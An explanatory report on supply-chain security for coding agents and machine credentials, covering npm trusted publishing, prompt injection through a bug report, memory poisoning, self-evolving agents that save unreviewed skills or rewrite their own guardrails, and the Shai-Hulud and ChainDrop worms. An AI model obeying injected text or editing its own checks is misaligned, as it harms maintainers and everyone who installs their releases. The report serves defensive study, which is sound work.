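# Security risks from self-modifying AI systems and non-human identities in software supply chains

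## Software supply chains, machine identities and agents that change themselves

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program before it runs, including the libraries it depends on, the systems that build it, the stores that distribute it and the accounts that operate them. A developer who needs to parse a date or draw a chart usually installs a library, which brings in other libraries. An application can therefore contain code from hundreds of people its developer has never met.

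Much of the work in a software supply chain is now automated. One program tests each change, another builds the release, another uploads it, and each needs an account or a credential. Security engineers call these non-human identities, a term that covers service accounts, API keys, access tokens and bots. They have recently been joined by AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands for a developer, and some also write notes or instructions that they load again in later sessions. A self-modifying agent is one that durably changes its own weights, memory, instructions, tools or workflow, so that it behaves differently afterwards. The security questions arise when such an agent holds or can reach the credentials used to release software to other people.

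### One release, from the edit to the installation

A small JavaScript library that parses dates might have one maintainer. She keeps its source code in a repository (a project folder and its history) on GitHub and releases it through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. A package registry is a public store from which developers and agents install code; PyPI is the equivalent for Python. GitHub owns npm, so news about the registry often comes from GitHub.

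A user reports that the library misreads leap years. If the maintainer edits the file herself, she acts under her own identity. Her credential is her GitHub account, which she logs in to with a password and a second proof, such as a code from her phone (two-factor authentication, or 2FA).

If she gives the job to a coding agent, it is less clear who is acting. The agent has its own login, but only to the company that serves the model. Codex keeps this login in a file named `auth.json` or in the operating system's keychain, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. For most other purposes the agent uses her identity. It typically runs on her laptop under her user account, its commands have whatever access she has left open to it, and the change goes to GitHub under her name unless she arranges otherwise. Her settings determine how much it does without her approval. In Codex's `Auto`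 preset, according to OpenAI, the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands in the working folder without asking, but needs her approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that uses the network.

Once the fix reaches GitHub, it goes through the build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated system that tests, builds and releases software. A workflow file in the repository lists the pipeline's steps. The pipeline has an identity separate from the maintainer's. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a new token, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which lets the job act as an app that GitHub has installed on the repository. The token's permissions are limited to that repository, and it expires when the job ends. On GitHub's own machines, a job can run for at most six hours. With two exceptions, events that the job causes with this token do not start further workflow runs, which prevents the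 pipeline from triggering itself in a loop.

None of this grants access to npm, so publishing needs another credential. For years this was usually an API key, a long string that gives whoever holds it some or all of an account's rights. npm's version is the access token. npm's *About access tokens* explains that the maintainer creates the token and copies it into GitHub's store of secrets, which lets the workflow complete npm tasks "as you". She can restrict the token to certain packages or network addresses. She can also let it publish without 2FA, even if the account and package rules require it. A thief who copies such a token needs no other credential to publish until it expires or she revokes it. Worms have spread using publishing credentials stolen from developers.

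GitHub is gradually closing this route. Since October 2025, new tokens that can write to the npm registry have expired after seven days by default, down from thirty, as GitHub announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025). npm plans to stop accepting these tokens for direct publishing in January 2027.

The replacement is an identity token, a signed statement of which workload is running. It is valid for minutes and can be exchanged for access. These tokens usually follow the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. The example token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* names the repository, the branch, the exact commit (the recorded change), the workflow file, the deployment environment and the user who triggered the run. It expires five minutes after it is issued.

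Trusted publishing lets a registry turn this statement into permission to release. On PyPI, the maintainer first tells the registry which workflow to trust for a package. When a release job runs, it gets an OIDC token from GitHub and sends it to the registry, which verifies where the token came from and compares its contents with what the maintainer registered. If they match, the registry returns an API token for that one project. The API token works like an ordinary one but expires after 15 minutes, which is long enough for an upload. Nobody has to create a key by hand or store it.

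npm has offered the same feature since July 2025, the date of GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). The maintainer of the date library would enter her GitHub name, the repository and the filename of the workflow, say `publish.yml`. npm's *Trusted publishers* describes the resulting credentials as ones that nobody can extract or reuse. PyPI is more cautious: in PyPI's *Security model* a leaked short-lived token still gives an attacker a narrow window, and trusted publishing leaves some other risks uncovered. Still, the change in what the credential stands for is real. OpenSSF's *Build provenance for all package registries*, from an industry group for open-source security, contrasts the older shared secret with a trust relationship that rests on the identity of the workload itself.

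Neither kind of token requires a person to be present at the moment of release. npm calls the missing check proof-of-presence, meaning that a person authenticates during the action. Staged publishing restores this check by having the workflow upload the new version to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. GitHub made staged publishing available to all packages in May 2026 (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026), but it remains optional. For trusted publishers set up since 3 September 2026, npm allows staging by default and direct publishing only if the maintainer adds it.

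The registry is the next identity to act, and it signs with its own key. When an authorised user publishes a package, npm generates a record of the publication. There may also be a provenance attestation, a signed record of which repository and workflow built the release. The attestation is signed through Sigstore, a public signing service. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, Sigstore checks the workflow's OIDC token, issues a short-lived certificate containing the build details, and enters it in a public log designed to expose tampering. For a public package from a public repository, trusted publishing through GitHub Actions produces the attestation automatically. npm warns that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code. The date library's attestation shows a stranger that the release came from that repository through `publish.yml`, but he still has to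 read the source to find out whether it deserves trust.

Most people who install the date library will not read it. A developer may run `npm install` directly or leave it to a coding agent or build pipeline, and may never have heard of the library if another package depends on it. The installation runs under the developer's identity, with access to their files and credentials. A package can include an install hook, which is code that runs automatically on installation. *Lifecycle scripts*, the manual of the rival package manager Bun, describes such scripts as arbitrary shell commands. Some packages legitimately need them to compile a component for the user's machine. But for years npm ran the hooks of every package in the dependency tree without prompting, as the security company Semgrep recalled in *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026).

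Version 12 of npm ended that default in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm now runs hooks in dependencies only if the project allows them, and it no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. A project records its approvals in a file. According to npm, each approval by default covers only the version that the developer reviewed. The block applies only to installation, so the library's ordinary code still runs whenever the stranger's program calls it.

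### What a coding agent reads

A coding agent adds more inputs to this chain, most of them plain text. Each Claude Code session starts with an empty context window, the span of text a model can consider at once, so anything the agent knows from earlier work must come from files. An instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, is a text file that a coding agent reads and follows when it starts in a folder. Teams might use it to record how to run the tests or where certain code belongs. They usually keep it in the repository, so everyone who copies the project gets it.

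Anthropic tells users that Claude treats `CLAUDE.md` as context, not as enforced configuration. A line in the file that forbids a command makes Claude less likely to run it. To rule the command out, the user needs a permission setting or a small program that runs before each tool call and can block the call. This program is also called a "hook", but it is unrelated to install hooks.

A skill is stored code or written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as preparing a release. In Claude Code, an instruction file at the top of the project loads in every session, while a skill loads only when the user invokes it or the model selects it as relevant. People write their own skills but can also download them from strangers, much as they download packages.

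An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. One server might let an agent search a bug tracker, and another might let it query a database. The protocol relies on existing standards for authentication and for delegating rights, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). An agent connected to several servers may hold or use several more tokens, each with its own permissions.

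All these channels are open to prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction. This can happen because the developer's request, the instruction file and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and nothing inside the model reliably separates instructions from information. Suppose the leap-year report described the bug but also included a passage addressed to any agent reading it. An agent might act on that passage with the maintainer's access, whereas a person would find it odd and ignore it. Security writers call an injection indirect when the text arrives through a document or a tool's output, as it does here, and direct when the person typing to the agent supplies it.

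### Four kinds of self-change

"Self-modifying" covers different kinds of change, some more common than others. The important differences are which part of the agent changes and whether the change lasts beyond the session.

The most far-reaching change is to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. An agent that changed its own weights would train on its own experience and keep the result. Coding agents in ordinary use do not do this. Anthropic names two mechanisms that carry knowledge from one Claude Code session to the next, instruction files and the agent's own notes, and both are text. The vendor sometimes replaces the model, which changes the agent's behavior, but the agent is not modifying itself in that case. As of late 2026, agents that retrain themselves are found mainly in research.

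Letting agents change their own memory and instructions is a standard product feature. Claude Code's "auto memory" stores notes that the agent writes from a user's corrections and preferences, and loads them at the start of every conversation. Codex has a similar function, which according to OpenAI's *Memories* carries preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls into later work. It was off by default in May 2026, so users who had access to it were not necessarily using it. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in `AGENTS.md` or other documents within the project, and to treat memories as a helpful aid to recall. Agents can write instruction files too. Claude Code's `/init` command examines a project and drafts its `CLAUDE.md`, or suggests improvements to an existing one. Since the file is ordinary text in the project folder, an agent with permission to edit that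 folder can usually also edit the file during other work.

The evidence is more mixed for tools and skills. Skills are an established part of both products, and OpenAI's *Customization* presents them as packages for repeatable processes, next to memories and MCP, but this does not show that the agents write skills for themselves. An optional version of `/init` can draft skills, but shows the user a proposal before it writes any files. *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on one developer's blog, lists a `skills` folder for learned procedures inside Codex's memory directory, but does not indicate how often the agent saves anything there. It seems that self-written skills have entered commercial coding agents, while agents that build up a large skill library over many tasks, with nobody checking the entries, are still mostly research systems.

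The last component is the agent's workflow and settings. Settings determine what the agent may do without asking and which servers it connects to. Workflow is the order in which it plans, calls tools, hands work to other agents and checks the result. A file's location can determine whether the agent needs approval to edit it. Codex keeps its personal configuration in the user's home directory, normally outside the project, so under the `Auto` preset an edit to it requires approval. That rule does not protect an instruction file inside the project. Coding agents can already help users change the agents' settings, and Claude Code's optional `/init` drafts blocking hooks as well as skills. Systems that repeatedly rewrite the program around the model, test the variants and keep the best one are again found mainly in research.

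The most common kind of self-modifying agent in late 2026 therefore changes only a handful of text files, while its model stays fixed until the vendor replaces it. A person could open and read these files, but the agent will load them the next time it runs whether or not anyone has read them.

### Two assumptions behind the usual controls

Application security, the practice of protecting programs and their users from attack, traditionally relies on two assumptions already seen in the walk through the release.

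One assumption is that a credential represents a person or a fixed program. An npm access token represents the maintainer, never has more permissions than she does, and loses access to a package when she does. An OIDC token represents a job in a named workflow at a named commit. If the assumption holds, an administrator who grants a permission can reasonably predict how the holder will use it, and an investigator who finds the credential in a log knows whom to ask or which program to inspect.

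The other is that reviewed code keeps behaving as reviewed. The text of a program sets the range of what it can do, even if its output varies, as the date library's does with different dates. A reviewer who has understood the text has therefore understood the program, and the verdict stands until the text changes. npm's approvals for install hooks follow this logic closely. A developer reviews and approves version 1.2.3, and the next version needs a new decision. Provenance attestations depend on the same logic, because a link from a package to its source is useful only if people can learn what the package will do by reading the source.

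In February 2026, NIST had not settled how agents fit these assumptions. Booth and colleagues asked the public how access systems should tell agents from people, and whether permissions could adjust when an agent gains new tools. They also asked how to give an agent "least privilege", meaning only the access its task requires, when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will need to do.

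## Assumptions about users and code that threat models say no longer hold

A threat model describes what an attacker might want from a system, how they could get it, and what the defenders rely on to stop them. Several recent threat models deal with agents and challenge both of the assumptions NIST asked about, which are easier to examine as four narrower ones. Defenders assume that an authenticated request reflects the wishes of the account's owner, and that the holder of a permission will keep using it for its intended purpose. They also assume that a signature on a program is a guide to what the program will do, and that a restart will clear out whatever an attacker did to a session.

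### The account and the person who steers it

Authentication has only ever established which account sent a request, not whose idea the request was. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this problem its standard name. Its example is a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, the system directory where the compiler was stored. To allow this, the company gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the billing records in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The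 operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

No program had malfunctioned. Hardy found a flaw in each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse any file name in SYSX, but some people have good reason to write there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse only BILL, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and could not indicate which applied to a given write. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise access to it. With capabilities,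 a customer can pass the compiler only a file that he has the right to write.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the story to AI agents, which it fits closely. If the maintainer's coding agent carries out a request that a stranger injected into the leap-year report, GitHub receives a properly authenticated change from her account. The change is logged under her name, with nothing to identify the stranger.

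The agent is harder to repair than Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics at one point in its code and its debugging output at another, so a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separate points, because it receives requests and reports in the same stream of text. Capabilities still help, because injected text cannot make an agent publish a package if the agent has no means of publishing, but an agent whose job is to publish needs those means. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, a later formal study by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates freedom from confused deputy attacks to the integrity of information flow, which roughly requires that untrusted input not influence trusted results. An agent that repairs code in response to strangers' bug reports can hardly meet that requirement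 strictly, since the reports are supposed to influence the code.

Logs become even less informative when people give agents their own passwords and tokens, which NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes as a common pattern. An investigator who finds such a token in a log may not know whether the person, that person's agent or a thief used it.

Delegation between agents adds steps between a request and its origin. Suppose the coding agent has fixed the leap-year bug and asks a separate release agent to publish a new version. The release agent authenticates the coding agent, and the registry authenticates the release agent. Both checks succeed, but each verifies only the immediate caller. The registry has no record that the maintainer asked only for a fix, or that a line in the bug report prompted the request for a release. *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the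 identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) describes this kind of problem as a gap between identity and authority.

NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorisation along the whole chain so that each step can narrow it. Such a token would prevent the release agent from publishing when the original request was only for a bug fix. It would help less if the maintainer had asked for a release and the stranger's text had affected only the release's contents.

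### Permissions and later behaviour

Hardy notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its licence, which expanded the program's permissions without changing its code. An agent that changes itself can create the reverse problem by behaving differently under the same permissions.

Suppose the date library has a release agent. A security reviewer reads the agent's program and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. He then registers the agent under its own identity, with no credential shared with a person, and permits it only to publish the date library. This arrangement is careful by the usual standards.

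Some weeks later, a build fails because a JavaScript file of time-zone rules is out of date. The agent searches for a fix and finds a page that recommends downloading a fresh copy from a certain address. It tries this, and the build passes. It then writes a short script that repeats the download before every build, and saves it as a new skill in its skills folder. Whoever controls that address, and may also have written the page, now decides what goes into part of the library.

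At the next release the reviewer's controls run as before.

| Control | What it compares | Result once the agent has the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Code hash | The agent's program with the approved version | Match, because the skills are in a separate folder |
| Identity | The credential with the registered agent | Valid, because this is the registered agent |
| Permission | The requested action with the approved action | Allowed, because the agent is publishing the date library |

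All three controls have worked correctly, but a stranger controls part of the release. The reviewer could extend the hash to the skills folder, but every new skill would then change the hash and need his approval, so he would have to read each one or approve some unread. Even then, changing the remote file would not change the hash, because the script that downloads it would be the same. If the agent runs on a hosted model, he cannot hash the weights either, since they are on the vendor's machines.

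Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities evolve while its levels of trust and authorisation stay the same. The article traces the idea to a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that develops practices for digital identity. Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) lists changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and access rights among the fundamental differences between agents and human identity holders. It also notes that agents can exist for seconds, appear in huge numbers, and be copies or forks of one another, which makes it hard to say which agent is accountable for an action.

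Kantara compiled the framework through discussion among a group of identity specialists. The chair proposed the major risks, the members commented each week, and he adjusted the list until they agreed. The group did not score the risks because it thought each organisation should do so for its own circumstances. The framework is therefore good evidence that specialists consider drift a real risk, but it does not show how often drift happens.

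### Signatures and the next version

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a specific sequence of bytes, and verification fails if anyone changes them. The provenance attestation for the release above would correctly name the repository and workflow, and anyone who followed it to the source code would find nothing wrong, because the agent fetched the harmful file during the build.

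Signing the agent itself raises a further difficulty. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, represent an agent at step t by its state, θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ). The letters correspond roughly to the four kinds of self-change: M to weights, C to memory and instructions, T to tools and skills, and W to workflow and settings. W also includes the rules by which the agent changes itself. The state then changes according to the rule

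θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where τₜ is the record of what the agent observed and did during the step, and rₜ is the feedback it received. For the release agent, τ includes the failed build and the page with the remedy, r is the news that the build passed, and f is the procedure that turns this experience into a saved script. Only T changes. A hash of the agent's program covers part of W and so stays the same.

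Outside text enters the rule through τ, so a stranger can influence the agent's next state without any credential. Parts of f can also belong to θ, so f itself can change, for example when an agent can rewrite the instructions that govern what it saves.

A reviewer who certifies an agent at step t certifies only that version, and the agent may have changed several more times before a user relies on the certificate. Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary software doesn't have this problem because its updates pass through a gate outside the program. Comparing each version with the one before may not solve the problem, because small losses add up. In their hypothetical example, an agent's compliance with its safety rules falls by 1% with every version. After 50 versions the total loss would be about 40%, though no single comparison would look alarming.

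### What a restart leaves behind

Restarting an agent that stores nothing between sessions returns it to its starting state and removes any injected instructions along with the old context. But a restart does not recall a package the agent published or undo its changes to other people's files.

If an agent has persistent memory, an attack can continue after the session in which it began. Suppose text injected into a bug report leads a coding agent to save a note that releases of the project need no tests. The maintainer notices something odd and closes the session, but her next session loads the note with the agent's other memories, without any further action by the attacker.

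Lin and colleagues sort attackers into tiers by the channel they control, from a user who can only type to the agent up to someone who can tamper with its model or tools before anyone installs them. They conclude that lasting control over an agent used to require something like this tampering, but that one successful message may be enough with a self-evolving agent, provided the agent judges the injected material worth keeping. They used 40 planted payloads to test how often agents keep such material.

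Recovery depends on which part of the agent has changed. A person who knows which note or skill to look for can read it and delete it, but deleting a note doesn't remove others the agent based on it. A change to the weights is worse because nobody can precisely roll it back.

### Where a self-evolving agent is open to attack

Lin and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if it meets three criteria. A signal of success or failure must guide its changes, which rules out a program that just appends every conversation to a store. The changes must persist across sessions. The agent itself must also decide when and what to change, without a person approving each step.

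This is narrower than durable self-change in general. A coding agent that saves notes from its user's corrections probably qualifies, since a correction is a kind of feedback, but not if it asks for approval before every save. The release agent qualifies because it saved the script in response to a passing build, without needing anyone's approval.

Lin and colleagues divide such agents into five modules.

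| Module | What changes | An example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | The model's weights | Corrupted training data |
| Cognitive Resource | Prompts, memory, stored examples | A false entry in memory |
| Execution | Tools and skills | Selection that favours dangerous tools |
| Self-Design | Workflow, permissions, the rules for changing | The agent rewrites its own guardrails |
| Collective | Relations among several agents | A compromised agent among the founding members |

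They cross these with five stages in the life of a change. For the release agent, Bootstrap is the reviewer's initial set-up. The agent reaches Propose when it drafts the download script, Evaluate when it tries the script out, and Commit when it saves the script to its skills folder. Serve is the next release, whose record can feed another change. The example shows why Evaluate matters so much, because the agent tested only whether the build passed, and a build can pass even with a malicious file of time-zone rules.

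Of the 25 cells formed by five modules and five stages, Lin and colleagues rate 17 critical, meaning that no effective defence exists, and 7 high, meaning that existing defences are insufficient. They find partial mitigation in only one. All five Self-Design cells are rated critical. They reason that security normally depends on separating a system from whatever enforces its rules, as when a program cannot edit the operating system's rules about memory. An agent that can rewrite its own workflow may also be able to rewrite its permission checks, and if those checks slow it down, any process that selects for performance will tend to remove them.

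These ratings are Lin and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. For each cell, they described the exposed interfaces, collected attacks from the literature and reasoned about how self-change would affect them. The matrix is a useful checklist for somebody designing an agent, but it does not show that 17 out of 25 attacks would succeed, or that any cell is more dangerous in practice than its neighbour. Having a person approve each change is an obvious defence, but the matrix covers only agents without that defence, because the third criterion excludes agents that have it from the definition of self-evolving.

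### What the OWASP lists cover

Most developers will learn about these threats from shorter summaries, such as the "Top 10" lists of risks published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Two of these lists apply here. The list for non-human identities dates from 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) said it was needed because earlier OWASP lists did not properly address machine credentials. OWASP's generative AI project added the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The table shows both lists. Entries in the same row share a rank but are otherwise unrelated.

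| Rank | Agentic applications | Non-human identities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Improper offboarding |
| 2 | Tool misuse | Secret leakage |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | Vulnerable third-party identities |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Insecure authentication |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | Overprivileged identities |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Insecure cloud deployment configurations |
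| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Long-lived secrets |
| 8 | Cascading failures | Environment isolation |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | Reuse of identities |
| 10 | Rogue agents | Human use of non-human identities |

The list for non-human identities covers mistakes made over a credential's lifetime, such as issuing it with too many rights, copying it into a file where others can find it, using it for several programs at once, or forgetting to remove it. Tenable (2025) defines the top entry, improper offboarding, as failing to deactivate or remove such an identity after its work is finished. The agentic list is mostly about the program that holds the credential. Its entries include goal hijack, in which an agent follows an attacker's instructions; memory poisoning, in which stored material alters an agent's behaviour long after the original interaction; and insecure communication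 between agents, which includes forged messages.

Neither list covers identity drift. None of the ten entries for non-human identities describes a credential whose holder has changed. The agentic list comes closer with its entries on memory poisoning and rogue agents, but the release agent was not rogue in any ordinary sense, and it had written the script in its memory itself, for a good reason.

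The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that five of the ten agentic entries are essentially about what a credential can access. For instance, it holds that an attacker who hijacks an agent's goal can do no more damage than the agent's access allows. That is right, and a good reason to keep access narrow, but narrow access offers limited protection in a software supply chain. A release agent must be able to publish to everyone who installs the library, and an attacker who controls what it publishes needs no wider access.

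OWASP makes these lists largely from expert opinion. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the work on the agentic list, describes hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments on a draft, and a review board that included people from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. It attaches a named incident to six of the ten entries. For the other list, according to Orca Security, OWASP used its standard risk-rating method and enlisted several security vendors, including Orca. The ranking considers how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, how bad the result could be in the worst case, how widespread the weakness is and how hard it is to detect.

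This process is good at producing a shared vocabulary, and it draws on people who see many incidents. It cannot establish how often each risk leads to harm. Some contributors also sell products that address the risks they helped to rank. A high rank on either list means informed people consider the risk serious.

### How much of this is new

NIST's post argues that many of these problems have "plagued identity management systems for decades". Password sharing long predates agents, long-lived keys have caused serious breaches for years, and administrators have always struggled to give each account only the access it needs. The trouble with approvals isn't new either. Attackers have sent employees repeated login prompts until somebody tapped "yes" to make them stop, and NIST expects users to respond the same way to an agent that asks too often. The post recommends building on existing standards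 for short-lived, narrow credentials and leaves its design principles for a later post.

A good deal of evidence supports this. In the 1970s, Hardy's compiler confused two sources of authority. According to Resilient Cyber, the incidents OWASP cited to justify its list of non-human identity risks include breaches at Okta in 2023 and at Microsoft and the Internet Archive in 2024. *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* (Hale, 2026) makes a similar argument for general technology readers.

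Others think the older models were a poor fit from the start. Cloud Security Alliance's *We are fixing the wrong problem in non-human identity security* objects to governing machine identities with models built around human users. Kantara's group set out to extend its framework for human credentials to agents and ended up writing a separate one, although it found considerable overlap in security risks. NIST itself acknowledges that agents create "novel" challenges. An agent can quickly try many routes to a goal, and NIST warns that even one with strictly limited access may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

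The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, and much depends on which assumption they mean. The risk that someone other than an account's holder is directing it is old, though language models have made it harder to address. Malicious software has also long been able to survive a restart, but it usually had to hide, whereas an agent with a memory has a folder that it is meant to write to and load. A program's ability to rewrite its own instructions during ordinary work, with no attacker present and no update for anyone to review, does seem new.

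The release agent is a hard case for the view that established identity practice is enough. It has its own identity, its permission is as narrow as its job allows, and a credential that expired after five minutes would have made no difference. Older methods can still help. A team can put an outside gate in front of the skills folder, as it does for source code changes, and require a person to read each new skill before the agent may load it. This review takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and it works only as long as the person keeps reading the skills.

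## Reported worms that spread on stolen publishing credentials

A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next without anyone directing it. Since September 2025, worms have spread through npm several times, and most were variants of one called Shai-Hulud. They can publish releases under a maintainer's name because npm treats anyone with the maintainer's token, even a stolen one, as the maintainer.

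The worms spread by following fixed steps, without using a language model, and would work just as well against developers who had never used an AI agent. AI tools appear in the reports mainly because their login files are worth stealing and because several of the poisoned packages were made for building AI software.

### How one installation leads to the next

If the maintainer of the date library runs `npm install` on her laptop and it fetches a poisoned package, the package's install hook starts the worm before the installation has finished. Microsoft found that ChainDrop, the Shai-Hulud variant of August 2026, first checks what kind of machine it is on. On a developer's machine, it starts a detached copy of itself that keeps running after the installation ends. In a build pipeline, it stays inside the job, where it can reach the job's secrets.

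Next the worm searches for credentials in files, command histories and environment variables (settings that programs pass to one another). On GitHub's build machines, it also reads the memory of the program that runs the job. That memory can hold secrets that are never written to disk. Researchers at the security company GitGuardian counted 469 places where ChainDrop looked for credentials, up from 189 in earlier variants, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

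The worm sends everything it finds to the attacker, but to keep spreading it needs the right to publish. It checks whether each npm token can write packages without 2FA. If one can, the worm looks up which packages the token's owner can publish. It downloads the latest release of each, adds itself and an install hook, raises the last part of the version number by one and publishes the result. Version 1.2.3 of the date library becomes 1.2.4. Many projects accept such small updates automatically because they normally contain only bug fixes. The library still parses dates correctly, so its users have little reason to inspect the code.

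Some of the people who install 1.2.4 maintain packages of their own, and the worm does the same to those.

Copies of ChainDrop can also share stolen GitHub tokens. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the worm can post a stolen token, thinly disguised, in a public commit message. Other copies search GitHub for these messages and keep any token that still works. A copy on a machine with nothing worth stealing may therefore still get a token from another victim.

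None of this requires the attacker, but the attacker can intervene. ChainDrop looks up the address of its server in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Late on 4 August, Unit 42 saw the attacker change that address for every copy of the worm with a single transaction. The server could also send back new code for the worm to run, although it sent none when Unit 42 tested it with dummy data.

### From leaked build secrets to a published worm

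In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular add-on for GitHub's build jobs, so that it printed the secrets of the jobs that used it into their logs, which anyone could read if the project was public. The attack was a forerunner of the worms. It showed that one shared component could expose the credentials of many unrelated projects, but it did not use those credentials to publish anything.

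In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm used stolen npm tokens to spread, adding its code to the top 20 packages in each victim's account, according to a StepSecurity analysis reported by Krebs on Security (2025). It ran on Linux and macOS but skipped Windows. The first wave faded quickly. A researcher told Krebs that no new packages had been infected for about six hours, though new versions of already infected packages still appeared occasionally.

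The November version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, introduced several techniques that ChainDrop later reused. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) lists searching the memory of GitHub's build machines as one of them. Another was running the main part of the worm with Bun, a legitimate program that runs JavaScript and manages packages. The worm downloads Bun from its official source.

In March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP used stolen credentials to move from one project to another, apparently choosing its targets itself. It began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that many projects run in their build pipelines. According to Akamai, the group pushed malicious commits to 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on. A tag is a label that can be moved to a different commit, so pipelines set to use one of those versions ran the attacker's code. Malicious updates appeared on 23 March in KICS, a scanner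 from Checkmarx, and on 24 March in LiteLLM, a Python library for using many different language models. Akamai attributes the LiteLLM releases to credentials reportedly taken from LiteLLM's build pipeline.

Of the two bad versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only if a program imported the package, according to Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026). Version 1.82.8 hid the code in a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so the package only had to be installed for the code to run.

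It is less clear how long people could install the malicious LiteLLM versions. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours, while Okta gives a window from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM had about three million downloads a day. Okta used the project's usual monthly total to make a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that the malicious code was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The attackers claimed to have taken over 300 GB of data but gave no evidence.

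Campaigns like this can continue after the poisoned releases are removed. The security company CloudSEK, quoted by Business Standard, warned that copied credentials can remain usable for weeks or months afterward. New npm publishing tokens expire after seven days by default, which helps against a thief who waits but does little against a worm that publishes within minutes.

Another wave, Mini Shai-Hulud, followed in April and May. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that it had reached more than 170 npm packages and a few on PyPI by mid-May. In May TeamPCP also published the worm's source code on GitHub. The code was soon removed, but research by Datadog, a monitoring company, cited in ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’*, suggests that others had already copied it. Since then, a resemblance to Shai-Hulud has been much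 weaker evidence of who is behind an attack. Later variants included Miasma, which Microsoft found in 32 Red Hat packages.

### ChainDrop, 4 August 2026

ChainDrop began with the GitHub account of the developer who maintained keyv, a small library for storing data, and several related packages that many JavaScript projects depend on. Likhith of StepSecurity reconstructed that morning's events in detail.

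At 09:02 UTC the attacker pushed a commit to keyv under the maintainer's name. It added the worm, an install hook and a test that checked for the hook, so that the addition looked deliberate. About 20 minutes later another commit deleted the test. At 09:35 the project's own release workflow published keyv 6.0.0 with a valid provenance attestation. The workflow used trusted publishing, so the attacker did not need an npm token.

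The first poisoned package from an unrelated publisher appeared at 09:38:13. If keyv was the source of that infection, the worm had completed the whole loop in three minutes and 13 seconds. Someone raised a public alarm at 10:17, and npm began removing releases at 10:39. By 13:20, Likhith could count 444 poisoned packages across 2,212 versions. The attacker had released 11 of them through the maintainer's projects, and the worm had published the other 433 packages.

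Aikido, another security company, also found 444 packages but only 1,381 versions, according to ITPro, while Integrity360 gives 452 packages and 2,251 versions. Such differences are reasonable because the outbreak was still going on while people counted. A few figures probably confuse packages with versions. ITPro's headline has "thousands of npm packages", and Trent mentions later tallies of more than 1,300 packages, which is close to Aikido's number of versions.

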